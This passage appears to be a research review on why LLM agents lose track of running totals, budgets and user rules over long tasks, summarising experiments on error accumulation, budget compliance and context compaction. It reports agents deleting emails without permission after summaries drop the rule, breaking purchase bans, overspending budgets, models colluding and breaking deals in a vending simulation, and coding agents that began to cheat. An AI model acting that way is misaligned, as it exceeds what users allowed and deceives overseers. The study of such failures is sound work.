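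Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that *p*ⁿ fits poorly, and proposed another formula. In their account, small errors in attention add up over the context and produce a wrong token once they cross a threshold. Accuracy depends on the length of the task, *c*, on a noise rate *r*, and on the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, the formula reduces to

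accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²))

If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100 percent at length 30, 63 percent at length 100 and 22 percent at length 200. With a constant hazard and the same 63 percent at length 100, accuracy would be 87 percent at length 30 and 40 percent at length 200. Under the new formula, accuracy on short tasks therefore gives little indication of the later decline. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three models from 2025. It fitted most of the data well, but failed completely on one task.

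### A running sum

The main experiment by Sinha and colleagues resembles keeping a budget. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. On every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the running sum and replies with the new sum. The model doesn't have to plan or use outside knowledge.

The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, at first without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 percent per turn, this would have taken 69 turns.

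The models did lookup and addition almost perfectly when either was the whole task. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running sum, their accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when they also had to look up each number, so the difficulty evidently came from combining the two operations while carrying a value forward.

To see whether models got worse during a run, Sinha and colleagues scored each update separately. An update counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous sum, even if that sum was already wrong. Accuracy still fell from turn to turn. The growing context could explain this, but so could the model's own mistakes in that context.

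Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes by rewriting the model's past answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. With a fully correct history, the models they tested first were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors.

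When a model conditions on its own earlier mistakes in a spending total, it becomes more likely to make another. This self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake, which already makes the balance wrong, but it affects how far the balance then drifts from the correct amount.

Turning on thinking stopped earlier errors from lowering the Qwen3 models' accuracy. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their thinking did not refer to their previous answers. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to solve the task rather than continue the text. Another is that the software removed their earlier thinking from the context.

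Less thorough remedies did not work as well. Gemma 3 models still showed self-conditioning when prompted to reason step by step. Telling models to check their previous sum on every turn helped some Gemma models early on, but used up their context sooner. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped considerably. This works here because the last sum contains everything the model needs, but an agent that must remember which suppliers it has contacted can't discard its old turns so easily.

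Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add within a single reply, with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Without written reasoning, models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. That rate may not apply to an agent working over 2,176 turns, with tool results and messages in between.

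These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence on 2026 models comes from different tasks. Lee found that some current models can follow 1,000 role swaps by reasoning. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026), a Claude model did less well on one set of sequential tasks. Its fitted accuracy was 0.987 per step, and it solved 55 percent of the 50-step tasks, close to the 52 percent expected if errors were independent.

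*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier mistakes can mislead newer models too. The study compared how often models solved each spatial puzzle with and without two wrong answers in earlier turns. For GPT-4.1, accuracy without the wrong answers hardly predicted accuracy with them (correlation 0.13). The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The wrong answers may therefore have disrupted Claude and Gemini less, but a correlation doesn't show how far accuracy fell.

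### A counter that holds until text interrupts it

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on a ledger of 400 records sent one per message. Each record had a short code, two numbers and a random string. The model had to reply with the number of records so far, the code in capital letters, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If a code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. All its replies, including the wrong ones, stayed in the context.

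Serval scored each part of the reply separately. Across 20 runs, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, and 20 more runs on a second machine gave the same result. It was much less reliable at recognizing duplicates, where the hazard rose from 0.0019 per step in the first 200 steps to 0.011 afterwards. At the later rate, only about one run in nine would complete another 200 steps without a duplicate-recognition error.

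Most of the late errors were either failures to recognize codes from at least 150 steps earlier or false alarms about new codes. The model raised one false alarm among 3,860 new records before step 200, and 39 among 3,740 after it. It did not get worse at recognizing codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. A purchasing agent has a similar task when it must remember whether it has already written to a supplier.

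Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before every record. The counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines. On one of them, the median first error came at step 114, and 63 percent of all replies had a wrong count. The prompt at step 100 was only about 14 percent longer than without this text. Errors in the codes and sums did not measurably increase, so a developer who checked only how well the model handled each record could miss the counting errors.

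Text meant to help did similar damage. A list of the codes seen so far reduced errors on duplicates, but it also broke the counter in all 20 runs, with the median first error at step 18. Repeating the rules before each record broke it in 6 of 8 runs. Developers often insert instructions or retrieved documents into an agent's context, and these results suggest they should check whether the agent can still keep count afterwards.

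In another experiment, Serval changed the count in one of the model's replies to 10 more than the true value. After 16 to 20 more steps, the model was still counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When an exact reminder, "last valid counter = N", came before every later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

The reminder also worked alongside the irrelevant text. Over 200 steps with that text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder and in none with one. When neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder, the counter failed in 19 runs. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable than a reminder at every step. Of the 15 runs that received a single reminder, 8 returned to the correct count for at least five steps, but 4 of those later lost it again. In all these tests, the reminder came from software that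 had the true count.

A model can keep this counter but not the running sum because each count follows from the last, as 58 follows 57, and every earlier reply shows the same pattern. For the running sum, the model has to find a number of up to two digits in a dictionary and add it to the total, and the earlier totals don't determine the next one. Serval gives much the same explanation and notes that a model could keep the counter just by continuing a pattern. That would also explain why the model kept counting so steadily from the corrupted value.

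Most budgets are more like the running sum, since each order changes the total by a different amount. Even a count of messages to one supplier is harder to keep than Serval's counter, because it rises only when a message goes to that supplier, possibly hundreds of steps after the previous one.

Serval's results come from one family of small models and one artificial task. Larger versions of Qwen3 recognized duplicates better, but the counter did not consistently improve with size. Without added text, the counter failed in 14 of 20 runs with the 4B model, in none with the 8B and 14B models, and in 2 with the 32B model.

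### Four numbers through 196 tool calls

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) used a task with no regular pattern to continue: computing MD5, an algorithm that turns a text into a 128-bit code called a digest. MD5 keeps four 32-bit numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and updates them in 64 rounds. Each round took three tool calls, and two calls at the start and two at the end brought the total to 196.

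The tools did the arithmetic exactly, but the model, gpt-oss-120b, had to call them in the right order, pass the right numbers between calls, and replace (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) with (*d*, new *b*, *b*, *c*) after each round. One wrong number changes the digest, and the later results don't reveal the mistake.

The run counts are as follows:

| Provider running the model | Correct digest | Wrong digest | No digest |
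| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fireworks | 21 | 13 | 71 |
| Groq | 0 | 2 | 71 |

Pai and Xian report a success rate of 62 percent on Fireworks, or 21 of the 34 runs that produced a digest. Those 21 runs are 20 percent of all 105. The 20 percent figure may be too low, because the 71 excluded runs include some that the researchers aborted during development. But the excluded runs also include some in which the model looped or stopped early, which a developer would count as failures. If errors are independent, a 62 percent success rate would require 99.75 percent accuracy per call, and a 20 percent rate would require 99.2 percent.

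The paper isn't fully consistent about these runs. It describes most of the runs without a digest as early collapses, but then states that nearly half of them stopped within the first 24 calls. Both providers have exactly 71 excluded runs, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Pai and Xian call the counts provisional. Correct digests are almost impossible to produce by luck, so their data show that this model can carry exact values through 196 calls, but not how often it can do so.

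The most common new error in failed runs was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round. Seven long runs skipped rounds 40 to 47, and none of them produced a correct digest. Errors that recur at the same place in several runs also depart from the independent-error model.

Success also depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the context. When the software removed it, the model usually looped or stopped within 12 to 24 calls. Moving the same reasoning into the model's visible replies did not help. Pai and Xian don't say how many runs they compared, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

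This seems to conflict with the results on Qwen3, which did well on the running sum without its earlier thinking. The difference may come from training. Qwen3's developers trained it to think again on each turn when earlier thinking was missing, whereas gpt-oss-120b apparently relied on its own notes during a long series of tool calls. Developers therefore can't assume that removing old reasoning to save space is harmless for every model.

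Pai and Xian also replaced the exact tools with a second copy of the model, which computed each operation three times and returned the majority answer. This made the arithmetic fairly reliable. But correcting every arithmetic result did not fix runs in which the first model had already passed along a wrong number.

### How long does a mistake last?

The three experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing their success rates would be misleading.

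| | Sinha and colleagues | Serval | Pai and Xian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value the model carries | a running sum | a count | four 32-bit numbers |
| Work per step | look up a number and add it | add one, and process a record separately | copy and reorder numbers; tools do the arithmetic |
| Models in the main test | Qwen3 and Gemma 3, 4B to 32B, no thinking | Qwen3-8B, no thinking | gpt-oss-120b, with reasoning |
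| What the researchers varied | work per step, past errors, model size, thinking | text before each step, past errors, reminders | earlier reasoning, source of the arithmetic |
| What the results support | more work per step and earlier mistakes raise the error rate | added text can break an easy count, and an exact reminder can restore it | exact values can survive 196 calls if earlier reasoning remains |

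These tasks gave the model no automatic feedback when its value was wrong. Agents often get such feedback, for example when a website rejects an order. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error without help also recovered from 56.8 percent of later errors. The assumption that a single error ruins the run is therefore too strict for many tasks. But a wrong spending total doesn't produce an error message, and the agent may not find out until the money is gone.

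Catching errors before they carry over to the next step can make very long runs possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, a 2025 study, tested a system on a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. The system gave each step to a separate model call, sampled several answers and accepted one only when it was far enough ahead in the vote. It completed over a million steps without an error. But voting helped only slightly in the running-sum task of Sinha and colleagues. If all the samples start from the same wrong sum, they can agree on the same wrong answer.

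Replacing the history with a correct summary can also help. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested three older models, Llama-3 70B, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4o-mini, on 100-turn conversations. In the conversations where the questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was 10 to 14 percent with the full history and 82 to 86 percent with a verified summary of the state.

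How much a correction helps with a budget depends on when it comes. Suppose a model gets one update in 1,000 wrong, and errors never cancel out. Without correction, the total would be wrong at an average of 37 percent of the steps in a 1,000-step run. If software restored the correct total after every ten steps, this would fall to about half a percent. But 63 percent of runs would still contain at least one error, and the agent could exceed its budget by placing an order before the next correction.

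## Do agents keep to their budgets?

An agent can exceed its budget because it lost track of its total, because it misjudged how much the rest of the task would use, or because it didn't stop when the budget ran out. Studies of agents with budgets rarely separate these causes, and most give the agent its running total. They are therefore better evidence of how well agents predict and stop than of how well they keep track. The running-sum experiments tested only the ability to keep a total and set no limit on it.

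### Predicting what a task will still cost

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested how well models predict what they will need to finish a task. They first recorded five models doing four kinds of task without a budget constraint: solving Sokoban puzzles, which involve pushing boxes to marked squares, answering questions with a search tool, fixing bugs in real software, and managing a simulated warehouse for 24 weeks. They then replayed the beginning of each recording to the same model, told it how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare that it could no longer finish within the budget. The budget covered money, time and storage space in the warehouse task, and the model's own computation, mainly tokens, in the others.

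The prompt stated past usage, so a model that couldn't add it up itself was at no disadvantage. The models also never had to stop at a limit, because the recorded runs were already over.

A range scored zero if it did not include the true remaining amount. Otherwise, its score was 1 minus the width of the range divided by the true amount, with a minimum of zero. If a task took 1,000 more tokens, a range of 900 to 1,200 scored 0.7, and a range of 100 to 1,200 scored zero because it was too wide.

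Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at predicting how much budget a task would need. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 75.8 percent, but its ranges contained the true amount only 23.1 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 71.1 percent, and its ranges did so 36.5 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and prediction quality, but they describe quality in one passage as the share of ranges that contained the true amount and in another as how well the model judged whether the task was still feasible. They give success rates for 15 of the 20 pairs of model and environment. Across those 15, the correlations between success and these two measures are 0.44 and 0.45, which are still too weak to make success a good guide to prediction quality.

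In all 20 pairs, when the amount actually used fell outside the predicted range, it was more often above the range than below it. The models were also slow to recognize failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Late warnings can still save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of automatically ending each run the first time the model declared the task impossible. Depending on the model, this would have saved between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The calculation doesn't subtract the tokens needed to ask the model for this judgment on every turn. GPT-5.2 Instant had the largest savings but also the most false alarms, calling the task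 impossible at 6.6 percent of the checkpoints in runs that went on to succeed.

For the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models with simple arithmetic. If an agent has spent *C* dollars in *k* of *T* turns, extrapolation predicts that it will spend another

(*C*/*k*) × (*T* − *k*)

dollars. A purchasing agent that has spent 340 dollars on four of six orders would expect to spend 170 more. The models usually beat this formula when predicting storage space, especially early in a run. For money the results were mixed, and the formula often did about as well. A developer who only wants a warning that a budget looks too small may therefore not need the model's opinion.

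Training helped much more with judging feasibility than with estimating amounts. After fine-tuning on examples, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at judging whether it could still finish a Sokoban puzzle rose from 25.5 percent to about 90 percent. But the ranges it estimated contained the true amount only 47 percent of the time, even after further training by reinforcement learning.

### Showing the agent what is left

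*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do better when they can see their budget. Its Budget Tracker adds a short note after every tool result, stating how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many remain. The agent also gets advice at the start on how to use the tools when the budget is large or small.

The researchers tried it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on three sets of difficult research questions, with a limit of 100 calls for each tool. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and question set. They also varied the limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web.

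| Tracker | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Average searches | Cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 5.2 cents |
| no | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 9.9 cents |
| yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 6.8 cents |

With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent was about as accurate as it was with no tracker and a limit of 100, and it cost 31.3 percent less. But when the limit was 10 in both cases, the agent spent more with the tracker than without it. Without the tracker, the agent tended to stop early because it concluded that it had found the answer or was stuck, and it made only about 14 searches when it was allowed 100. So the tracker mainly corrected underspending. The experiment couldn't show whether agents keep to a limit, because software ended every run that used up a tool's budget.

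Some of the gain may have come from adding any text at all. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared several prompts for a coding agent with a fixed token limit enforced by software. The agent repaired 53.5 percent of programs with no added sentence, 57.9 percent with a sentence stating the budget, and 60.7 percent with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Reporting the remaining tokens on every turn also did no better than a neutral message. Liu and colleagues' main comparison was with an agent that got no added text, so it can't rule out the same effect.

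The context-window count that Anthropic supplies to some of its models is a similar note, but it covers text, not money.

### Training agents to finish within a budget

An agent that sees its exact remaining balance can still exceed it. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mainly in AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. Each agent had a budget of tokens, app calls or steps, and was told after every turn how much was left. A step was one block of code, however many calls it contained.

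To measure compliance, the researchers let agents continue past the limit and recorded how often they finished within it, which makes the study a fairly direct test of stopping. Before additional training, the 9B model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of runs. With a budget of 36 steps, it completed the task within budget in 37 percent of runs, and the 4B model did so in 19 percent.

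Token budgets also test prediction, because the length of a reply isn't known until the reply is written. Step budgets are simpler because every step uses exactly one unit, so an agent can always stay within a step budget if it reserves one step for ending the task.

Lamb and colleagues then trained the models with different rewards. Models rewarded only for completing the task still complied poorly, even though the prompt stated the budget. The stronger budget-aware rewards improved compliance substantially at both model sizes, but no method achieved perfect compliance at every budget.

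These rewards also affected how many tasks the agents solved. One method, Gate, gave credit for a solved task only if the agent stayed within budget. A stricter version, Gate-Neg, also gave a penalty of −1 for any overspending. Gate-Neg generally produced the highest compliance, but the share of tasks its agents solved within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for Gate. The penalty may have made agents too cautious near the limit. Lamb and colleagues note that the developers of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, used a similar penalty when training it to work at different levels of effort.

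Stopping every training run at the limit did worse than Gate by an average of 7.6 points. An agent trained this way can't overspend during training, so its perfect compliance there doesn't show that it has learned to stop by itself. A developer who tests an agent only behind a hard cap can't tell whether it would stop by itself either.

The 9B model trained on step budgets between 10 and 29, and the better methods kept their advantage in tests with budgets between 4 and 36, on harder tasks with unfamiliar apps, and on a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. The agents had learned to economize on steps as well as to stop. They made about 1.9 app calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The model rewarded only for success made about one call per step at every budget.

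Lamb and colleagues tested one family of small models and trained most methods only once, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. They conclude that a strict budget still needs an external cutoff.

### Running a business for a year

Simulated businesses test how agents handle money over much longer periods. In Vending-Bench, a series from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the agent's balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs, and Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version in which three models competed. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. This result isn't comparable with the human estimate because rivals can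 undercut prices and take customers.

A high final balance shows that an agent traded well, but whether it also kept track of its money depends on how it learned its balance. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 100,000 yuan each to run up to four online stores for a simulated year, which could take as many as 4,000 turns. The agent can look up its bank balance with a tool, and each check takes ten minutes of a 600-minute working day. The software also warns it when the balance no longer covers the day's operating costs.

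Over a year, the agent's history far exceeded what it could read at once. Whenever the text reached 120,000 tokens, the software deleted the oldest parts, which happened 1,495 times in 90 runs, or about 17 times per run. The agent could save up to 20 notes, but most of its old receipts were gone, so it could not have added up its spending from the context, though it did not need to.

GPT-5.6 Sol finished with the most money, an average of 1,431,425 yuan. Four of the 18 models went bankrupt in some of their runs.

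Agents did worse in a simulated software company. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each agent one million dollars and 500 simulated days, and ended the run if cash fell below zero. Agents could query the company's databases and write programs, and the strongest ones wrote code to forecast cash. Even so, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above the starting amount in their best runs. No model did as well as a fixed set of rules that used no language model. In a third simulation, from *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), eleven models survived all 132 simulated months in only 16 percent of runs.

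In the online stores and the software company, the agent could look up its financial position at any time, so these bankruptcies don't show that it failed at arithmetic. Chen and colleagues found that performance was associated with other skills, such as forecasting delayed consequences and adapting to competitors. An agent might also go bankrupt because it checked its balance too rarely, which is different from being unable to calculate it.

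The limit in these simulations is also easier to notice than most spending limits, because a business that runs out of money has to close. A purchasing agent with a 500-dollar limit, by contrast, may be using a company card that allows purchases of thousands of dollars.

### What happens when nobody supplies the count?

One part of the experiment by Nabi and colleagues comes close to answering this. An agent using the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B tried to repair 136 short Python programs, each in four separate runs. In one condition, the prompt stated a total budget of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two repair attempts. The software neither reported the agent's usage nor enforced the limit.

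The agent used an average of 9,281 tokens per run, about six times the stated budget. Without any mention of a budget, it used an average of 10,088. Token use was therefore 8 percent lower when the budget was stated, but staying within the budget would have required a reduction of about 85 percent. Nabi and colleagues don't report how many runs exceeded the budget, but 121 of the 544 runs reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, so at least 22 percent did.

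This result may exaggerate how badly an agent would keep to a budget of money. An agent that places orders can add up the prices in its context, but the context has no record of how many tokens it has used. The token budget also counted the whole conversation again each time the software called the model, so the agent would have had to estimate the length of every previous prompt. Nabi and colleagues point out that agents might do better with limits on the number of actions, which they can count exactly.

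Even if the agent knew it had used up its budget, it also had no simple way to say so and stop. The software kept asking for another repair until the program passed its tests, the run reached a limit, or three replies contained no code.

Agents in real deployments do sometimes run up costly overruns. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents between 2023 and 2026 from 21 software frameworks for building agents. In a typical case, an agent repeats a failing request, at a few cents per attempt, until the bill reaches thousands of dollars. Khan searched specifically for overruns, so the catalogue can't show how often they happen. Some of the frameworks had no spending limit, so in those cases the agent had no budget to follow.

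The table shows how few of these experiments leave the count to the model.

| Experiment | Who keeps the running total? | What happens at the limit? | What it mainly tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| running-sum experiments | the model | there is no limit | tally |
| Lin and colleagues | software | nothing, because the run is a recording | prediction |
| Liu and colleagues, Budget Tracker | software | software ends the run | use of the remaining budget |
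| Lamb and colleagues, compliance | software | the agent can continue | stopping, and prediction for token budgets |
| Fan and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | software, on request | bankruptcy | prediction and planning |
| Nabi and colleagues, unenforced budget | nobody | the agent can continue | tally, prediction and stopping together |

Few studies test whether an agent overspends when it has to keep the total itself, and none of them uses a fixed sum of money. Many agents probably would overspend. The untrained models in Lamb and colleagues' study often went over budget even with an exact balance in front of them, and an agent without one can also get the total wrong. But this is an inference from small models and token budgets, and we can't estimate from it how often a current frontier model would go over a 500-dollar budget.

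A direct test would state a dollar limit, leave the receipts in the context and let every order go through. To tell whether an agent overspent because it miscounted or because it disregarded the total, researchers would also need the agent's estimate of its spending before each order. Asking for the estimate during the run would interfere, because the agent would have to write the total down and could then use it. Researchers could instead ask afterwards by replaying the run to the same model, as Lin and colleagues did, but without supplying the amount spent.

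## Do agents keep earlier commitments when the context grows or is summarised?

Many of an agent's commitments don't require it to keep a running total. A user may tell it to get approval before deleting anything, use one of two similar accounts, or skip a planned step, and the agent must follow that instruction for the rest of the task. Most such commitments take only a few bits to remember, but agents still break them, and the forbidden action alone rarely shows why.

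### Four causes that look alike

The purchasing agent might order a printer during a freeze for several reasons. A summary may have left out the finance department's notice of the freeze. The notice may still be in the context, among hundreds of other messages, but not affect the decision. The agent may be relying on an earlier message that ended the previous freeze. Or it may state correctly that a freeze is on but order the printer anyway because a colleague called it urgent.

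To tell these cases apart, a developer needs the exact text the model received before it acted. The developer can then change one part of that text and rerun the step several times, because the model's output can vary between runs.

| Cause | What the text contains | Change that should prevent the violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the rule is gone | no current notice | put the notice back |
| the rule is present but not used | the current notice | repeat the notice at the end, or remove unrelated text |
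| the agent uses a stale version | the current notice and an older one | remove the older notice |
| another goal comes first | the current notice and a reason to ignore it | remove the reason |

The tests can overlap, since repeating a rule may help the model find it but may also give it more weight against a competing goal. It can help to ask the model, in a separate copy of the run, whether a freeze is on, although the question may prompt it to look for the notice. The agent's later explanation is weaker evidence because the model writes it after reading the user's complaint.

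### When a summary leaves out the rule

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had an agent review an inbox and suggest deletions, but told it not to act until the user gave permission. Once the text exceeded 100,000 tokens, a summary replaced it. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorize any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

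The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 percent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 percent). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions instead of 30. The instruction's absence from the summary therefore explains many of the deletions but not all of them.

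*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the cause more directly. Seven models each received a rule, such as a ban on purchases above 100 dollars, and later a request that would break it. They never broke a rule while the full history was in context, but did so in 30 percent of episodes after the history was compacted into a summary. One model, GLM-5.1, broke the rule 60 percent of the time when Chen removed it from the summary, and never when Chen put it back into the same summary.

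Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. With summaries by GLM-5.1, all three agents tested broke the rules in 7 to 13 percent of runs. With summaries by DeepSeek or Claude, they did so in 33 to 93 percent. An agent's low rate of violations may therefore be due to the model that writes its summaries.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organization, such as a purchasing freeze, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, which models tend to follow without being told. Chen used very short summaries, which probably made the effect larger than usual, and gave the rules in ordinary messages. Violations did not increase when Chen put the rules in the system message, which contains the operator's instructions and which some software leaves unchanged during compaction.

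Stronger models also lose rules when their context is summarised. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild a program from its behaviour. Three rules banned copying the original, using the internet and submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the previous one, so later summaries usually lack any rule that an earlier one omitted.

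Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73, even though they were explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist. A developer might not notice these omissions from the task scores, which hardly changed with earlier and more frequent compaction for the two models with context windows of about a million tokens. The missing rules don't explain why some agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

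Salle and colleagues found that summaries in 44 real coding sessions omitted 6 percent of feature requirements, 36 percent of instructions about how to work, and 37 percent of instructions about what not to touch. An agent can often recover a feature requirement from the code it has already written, but that code doesn't show which files the agent was told not to edit.

Overall, 81 percent of the users' constraints survived in these sessions. In Wang and colleagues' test on constraints from real software issues, no summarization method kept more than 28.6 percent. The two figures can't be compared directly, because Salle and colleagues included feature requirements, which survive best, and studied Claude Code sessions, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models.

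### How much does a summary have to carry?

The rules in these experiments were short (Chen's took about 47 tokens), so the summaries had room for them. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules, though not correctly.

Other commitments are difficult because of their size, but a budget total is small. If a 500-dollar budget is counted in cents, the amount spent has 50,001 possible values, from 0 to 50,000 cents, and fits in 16 bits (log₂ 50,001 is about 15.6). "340.00 dollars spent" is therefore an adequate summary of any number of receipts.

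Suppose an agent may contact each of 1,000 people at most once. Each person has either received a message or not, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of contacted people. An exact record needs a different value for each set, so it takes 1,000 bits.

Fewer bits are enough near the start. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 people from 1,000, so recording which 10 have been contacted takes 78 bits. Once 500 have been contacted, it takes about 995 bits.

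A database can easily store a thousand bits, which is only 125 bytes. But in a written summary, 500 names at four tokens each would take 2,000 tokens, and the longest summaries in Chen's tests had a limit of 300 words. A model asked for a readable summary is more likely to write "contacted about 500 people, mostly in sales". That may be true, but the agent can't use it to check whether it has written to a particular person.

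Summaries save space by grouping details that have something in common. A total can replace a list of receipts, because a budget depends only on their sum, but an arbitrary list of names can't be shortened without losing some of them. No single name seems important for the next step, and a reader of the summary won't notice that one is missing. If each name had a 99 percent chance of surviving each round of summarising, about 48 of 500 would be lost after ten rounds.

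Salle and colleagues cite a result from *Recursive Language Models* (2025) that fits this account. A GPT-5 agent that used compaction scored 70.5 on a web research benchmark but 0.1 on a task whose answer depended on nearly every line of the input.

An agent with an incomplete list can still keep the rule if it skips everyone it might already have contacted, but it will then miss some people it should have written to. It can avoid this problem by working through the 1,000 people in a fixed order, because it then only has to remember its position, which has 1,001 possible values and takes 10 bits.

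Storing rules separately from the summary solves only part of the problem. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy constraints from the user's messages into a separate list, and more than 90 percent survived. This method would preserve the rule "contact each person at most once", but not the names of the people contacted, because those come from the agent's own actions rather than the user's messages.

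### Rules in view that the model does not use

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) studied rules that stayed in the context. Twelve models investigated a simulated server fault under eight formatting rules, which they had read in a policy file in the second turn. Some rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and others banned something, such as bullet points.

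In the main condition, the context also included about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73 percent of runs at turn 5 but only 33 percent at turn 16. It still included the incident number every time. The text never grew much beyond 35,000 tokens, so the ban was still in the context. Three of the four models with detailed data showed this pattern, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule.

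Gamage attributes the decline to attention spreading over more text. The model may also find it easier to keep including incident numbers because it can follow the example of earlier replies that did, while a reply that obeys a ban gives it nothing to copy. All eight rules concerned formatting, and Gamage notes that nobody has tested whether compliance falls at the same rate for bans with real consequences.

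Other studies find that compliance falls over long conversations and as rules accumulate. In *SEQUOR* (2026), accuracy on a single constraint fell by 26 percent over 50 turns, and models had more difficulty when users added constraints one at a time than when they gave them all at once. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes earlier work in which the strongest models' compliance stayed stable up to a certain number of rules and then fell sharply.

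*Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that with 80 rules, almost no answer from any of five models followed every rule. The models may still have kept most of the rules, since a model that kept each one 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all 80 in only 0.95⁸⁰ = 1.7 percent of answers. The review also reports that repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90 and 100 percent, which suggests that the models could follow the rules but did not use the earlier copy.

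Instructions can also conflict. In an example from *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), GPT-5-mini was given eight instructions and broke four of them by following another, which was to write its output in the JSON data format. Repeating those four would not help if no answer can satisfy all eight.

### Outdated and incomplete versions

If a rule has changed several times, the context may contain both the current version and older ones. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls it "state drift" when the relevant fact is in the prompt but the agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of it.

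They counted a failure as drift only after ruling out other explanations in a fixed order. They first checked whether the fact was in the prompt, whether the question had a clear answer, and whether the model had understood what kind of answer was needed. They then looked for formatting errors, invented answers where the model should have declined, and faulty reasoning from the correct current value.

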